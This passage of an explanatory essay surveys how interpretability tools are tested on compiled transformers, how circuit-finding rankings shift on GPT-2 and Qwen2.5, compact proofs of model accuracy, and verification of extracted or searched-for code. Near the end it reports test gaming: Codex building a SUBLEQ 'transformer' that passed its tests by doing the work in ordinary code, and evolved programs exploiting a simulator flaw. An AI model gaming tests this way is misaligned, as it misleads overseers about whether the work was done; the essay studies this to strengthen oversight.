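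Checking every input up to that length is usually impractical, but a statistical version of the result needs only samples. If the two transformers disagree on a share ε of random strings up to a large enough length, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. For example, a limit of 0.006 per cent at the first length would become 0.018 per cent at any greater length. Applying this to an extracted program would first require compiling it into a transformer of the same kind. The result also does not cover inputs that someone chooses deliberately, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* shows that no such length can be computed for the broader class that C-RASP describes.

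Findings about mechanisms also depend on the choice of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transformer with two attention heads that performs an induction task perfectly. One head looks less important when judged by gradients on single inputs, so someone shrinking the network would remove it. But this is the head whose attention moves to follow the repeated token when the input changes slightly, and without it the network handles deliberately altered inputs worse. The paper's method turns a finding about one input into a guarantee for all inputs within a set distance of it. Many published findings have no such guarantee. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites studies in which well-known circuits failed strict tests of whether their parts were necessary and sufficient, and generalised poorly to adversarial examples.

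### Testing interpretability tools on known mechanisms

Researchers have tried to measure directly whether one kind of evidence carries over between designs. They test an interpretability tool on models whose mechanisms they know, then check whether it works equally well on ordinary trained models.

Thurnherr and Scheurer built TracrBench, a collection of compiled transformers, to test interpretability tools. The work was slow in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo could write only 57 of 101 test programs correctly in RASP, compared with 96 per cent in Python. They recommend the collection for testing tools but not for developing them, because Tracr's weights are so unlike trained ones. Like Lindner and colleagues, they see success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a tool.

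Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the test more realistic by training new transformers to imitate the internal steps of compiled ones. During training, they copied values from one run into another and rewarded the new transformer if its output changed in the same way as the compiled one's. They also copied values in the parts with no counterpart in the compiled model and penalised any change in the output, so that these parts could not be used to perform the task. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network than Tracr's do. InterpBench contains 86 such models, 85 from RASP programs and one from a simplified version of the circuit for naming the recipient in a sentence.

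Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding tools on 16 of the models and checked which connections each tool found:

- ACDC, which replaces the signal on one connection at a time and removes the connection if the output hardly changes, did best.
- EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of such replacements from gradients at several points, did about equally well.
- Subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep, came close behind when it worked on connections. It did clearly worse when it worked on whole components.
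- EAP, a cheaper version of EAP-IG with a single gradient estimate, did poorly.

Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had shown little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so knowing the correct circuits helped to tell the two methods apart. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reported that a newer tool, CircuitLasso, exactly matched EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 models. Between 72 and 81 per cent of the errors that CircuitLasso, EAP-IG and EAP made were missed connections. In a safety audit, missing a real connection is worse than including a false one, because the missed part may be the harmful one.

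Besides finding the right connections, explaining a circuit requires working out what its parts do. The earlier benchmarks left this out, but *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can do it.

### Whether the rankings held on ordinary networks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit-finding tools on an InterpBench-style model and on ordinary language models, using the recipient-naming task for both. For the InterpBench-style model, whose circuit is known, the score is the chance that a tool ranks a true connection above a false one. Nobody knows the true connections in the ordinary models, so the score there measures how much the circuits a tool finds differ in behaviour from the full model.

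| Tool | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 (0 is best) | Qwen2.5 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EAP-IG, gradients taken at internal states** | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| **EAP, replacing signals with averages** | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| **Learned mask over connections** | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **EAP, replacing signals from another input** | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| **EAP-IG, gradients taken at inputs** | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
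| **Information flow routes** | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| **Exact replacement of each connection** | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| **Random choice** | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

EAP-IG did well on all three models, but much of the rest of the ranking changed from one model to another. Across all ten tools that Mueller and colleagues tried on these models, the rank correlation between results on the known circuit and results on Qwen2.5 is about 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between results on the known circuit and results on GPT-2 is roughly zero.

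Exact replacement scored worse than random choice on the known circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2. This seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues, who call InterpBench a worst case because a tool that fails on such small models should not succeed on large ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact replacement may have done worse because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples. A test model can also be difficult in ways that ordinary models are not. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were unusually small, perhaps because training had continued until the models were perfect. The small gradients may explain why plain EAP did badly there.

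Another possibility is that the scores on GPT-2 are misleading, since they don't compare a circuit with the right answer. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested a widely used score of this kind. To score a circuit, researchers replace all the signals outside it and measure how close the outputs stay to the full model's. Geng and colleagues took pairs of equally large circuits found by automatic tools and checked which one gave the model's own answers more often on new inputs. The circuit that did so less often got the better score in 8.7 per cent of pairs on InterpBench models and 18.0 per cent on ordinary language models.

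Someone who had measured the score's reliability only on known mechanisms would therefore have expected about half as many errors as occur on ordinary models. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and the pools of circuits differed. Most errors were small, with the preferred circuit typically giving one or two percentage points fewer matching answers. But errors became more common when the researchers replaced the outside signals with zeros instead of values from another input, rising to 28.9 per cent on InterpBench and 41.2 per cent on ordinary models. *CircuitKIT* (2026) likewise warns that changing the type of replacement can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding tools.

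Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacement itself, which gives the remaining parts unfamiliar inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 of the misjudged pairs, the better circuit got the better score in 96.

Partly compiled networks, like the one in *Compiling to transformers*, could make test models more like real ones. A tool for finding mechanisms should be able to find the compiled program among ordinary trained weights. Success would be better evidence that the tool works than success on a fully compiled model, although researchers would still know the right answer for only one part of the network.

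### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can sometimes use a finding about a mechanism to prove something about the network itself, so the evidence doesn't have to carry over from another design. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers that had learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP.

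The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the integer just below it, and it copies what it attends to. For the list 5, 9, 20, 7, nearly all the attention goes to 20.

The most direct way to prove accuracy is to run the network on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes averages. If we look only at lists that end in 7 and have 20 as their largest number, and the network is right on all those containing only 20, 7 and 5 and all those containing only 20, 7 and 9, then it must also be right on 5, 9, 20, 7. So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers, and a further argument covers all their orders at once. The shortest proofs also use the details of the mechanism, for example by treating all numbers well below the largest as one case.

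| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| **Try every list** | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| **Check lists with at most three different numbers** | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| **Also use the details of the mechanism** | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows. The guarantee gets weaker because a proof must use the worst case for everything it doesn't calculate, and those worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 0 and 10 to the right answer's score in one situation, and 10 and 0 in another. The total is always 10, but a proof that finds each part's minimum separately can guarantee only 0. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this loss by moving whatever two parts have in common into one of them. Without that step, the guarantee in the last row falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

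Simplifying each of the matrices that determine attention introduced small errors. In principle, these could combine so badly that the proof guaranteed nothing, although in the real networks the combined error was tiny. Nobody could give a short reason why it was so small, and the only way to show it was to multiply the matrices and check.

These proofs have an advantage over ordinary interpretability findings. The computer calculates the guarantee from the network's actual weights, so a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee weak but not false. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this to compare two research groups' conflicting explanations of how small networks learn to combine permutations, such as two ways of rearranging five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Using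 their own, they proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, though the proof ran only three times as fast as trying every input.

People had to write each of these proofs for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity in several layers as a combination of features. A fixed procedure could then turn any crosscoder into a proof. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful limits for single MLP layers, but for the whole model the error terms are too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

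### Extracting code and verifying it

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made a more ambitious proposal. A model would learn a task through training, automated interpretability tools would extract its method as code, and automated theorem provers would check that the code meets human requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader framework, which requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both.

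One strength of the plan to extract code is that the extracted program doesn't have to agree with the network if it replaces it. A mismatch may make the program less useful, but the proof is about the program that people run. The 0.006 per cent limit matters only to someone who keeps using the network.

Extraction is the weakest step at present, since nobody has decompiled a language model. One version of Tegmark's proposal needs no extraction. It requires a system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, even if nobody understands the system. However capable the system is, it can't prove a false statement. Kleppmann (2025) makes the same point about AI-written software in *Prediction*. It doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and the checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

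Critics mostly accept this but object to what the proofs would have to cover. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't supply such rules for real situations. Even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals that depend on predicting biology would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because systems limited to what people can verify would lose out to more capable ones.

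These objections are convincing for claims such as "this molecule will not harm anyone". They are much weaker for claims about software, such as "this program never reads another user's files", because the rules of a programming language are complete and people wrote them down.

Verification of that kind has long taken a lot of work, as CompCert's proofs show, but language models can now do part of it. Dafny's post describes a tool that uses them to add the logical annotations Dafny's verifier needs. Kleppmann predicts that AI will reduce the work enough for verification to become common, which would remove one of the main practical objections to verifying extracted code.

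Even when proofs are easy to produce, people may still prove the wrong thing. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing proofs to writing specifications, since someone still has to decide which properties matter. "Never crashes with a memory error" is a useful and precise specification for a software library, but nobody has a comparable definition of giving harmless advice. Easier verification will therefore probably do more to secure the software around an AI system, such as the code that limits which files it can open, than to establish that the system itself behaves well.

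### An AI that searches for programs

A future AI system might avoid the extraction problem by searching for programs instead of training weights. Language models already do this on a small scale. Astra, for example, played Breakout better with a Python program than with a neural network.

This approach has the advantage of producing code from the start. People could read the code, change a line, run a proof tool on it and compare two versions. Because the program is what runs, evidence about the code would be evidence about the system, and nobody would need an alignment map or have to guess which of several explanations is correct.

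This advantage shrinks as programs get longer. The Transformer Program for listing tokens by frequency was 2,000 lines of ordinary Python, but nobody worked out its overall method. A search that rewards only performance does not favour clear code, and for tasks such as recognising digits, a clear program may not exist.

The more serious objection is that many safety problems come from selecting whatever scores well, and a search over programs does this just as training does. In the 1990s the software engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to write programs that brake landing aircraft with a cable. Some programs got excellent scores because of a flaw in the simulator. They applied a force too large for it to store, so it recorded the force as zero.

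The circuits that Geng and colleagues compared show a milder form of the same problem. Although a circuit is an explicit list of connections, the higher-scoring of two circuits was often the worse one. What researchers know about optimising an imperfect score should carry over almost entirely to a program search, though what they know about gradient descent in particular may be useless there.

Program search produces readable code, which makes such failures easier to catch. When Codex built a SUBLEQ "transformer" that passed its tests by doing much of the work in ordinary code between the layers, anyone who read the code could see it. The same trick inside millions of weights might have gone unnoticed. This benefit weakens if the search continues after people start rejecting the programs they can see are bad, because the programs that survive are then the ones whose faults reviewers miss.

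Proofs are a more reliable check than reviewers on designs found by search, because no amount of searching can produce a valid proof of a false statement. The search can still exploit any difference between the statement and what people wanted. For example, a proof that Feldt's programs kept the simulated force within its limit would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the real force stayed within that limit.
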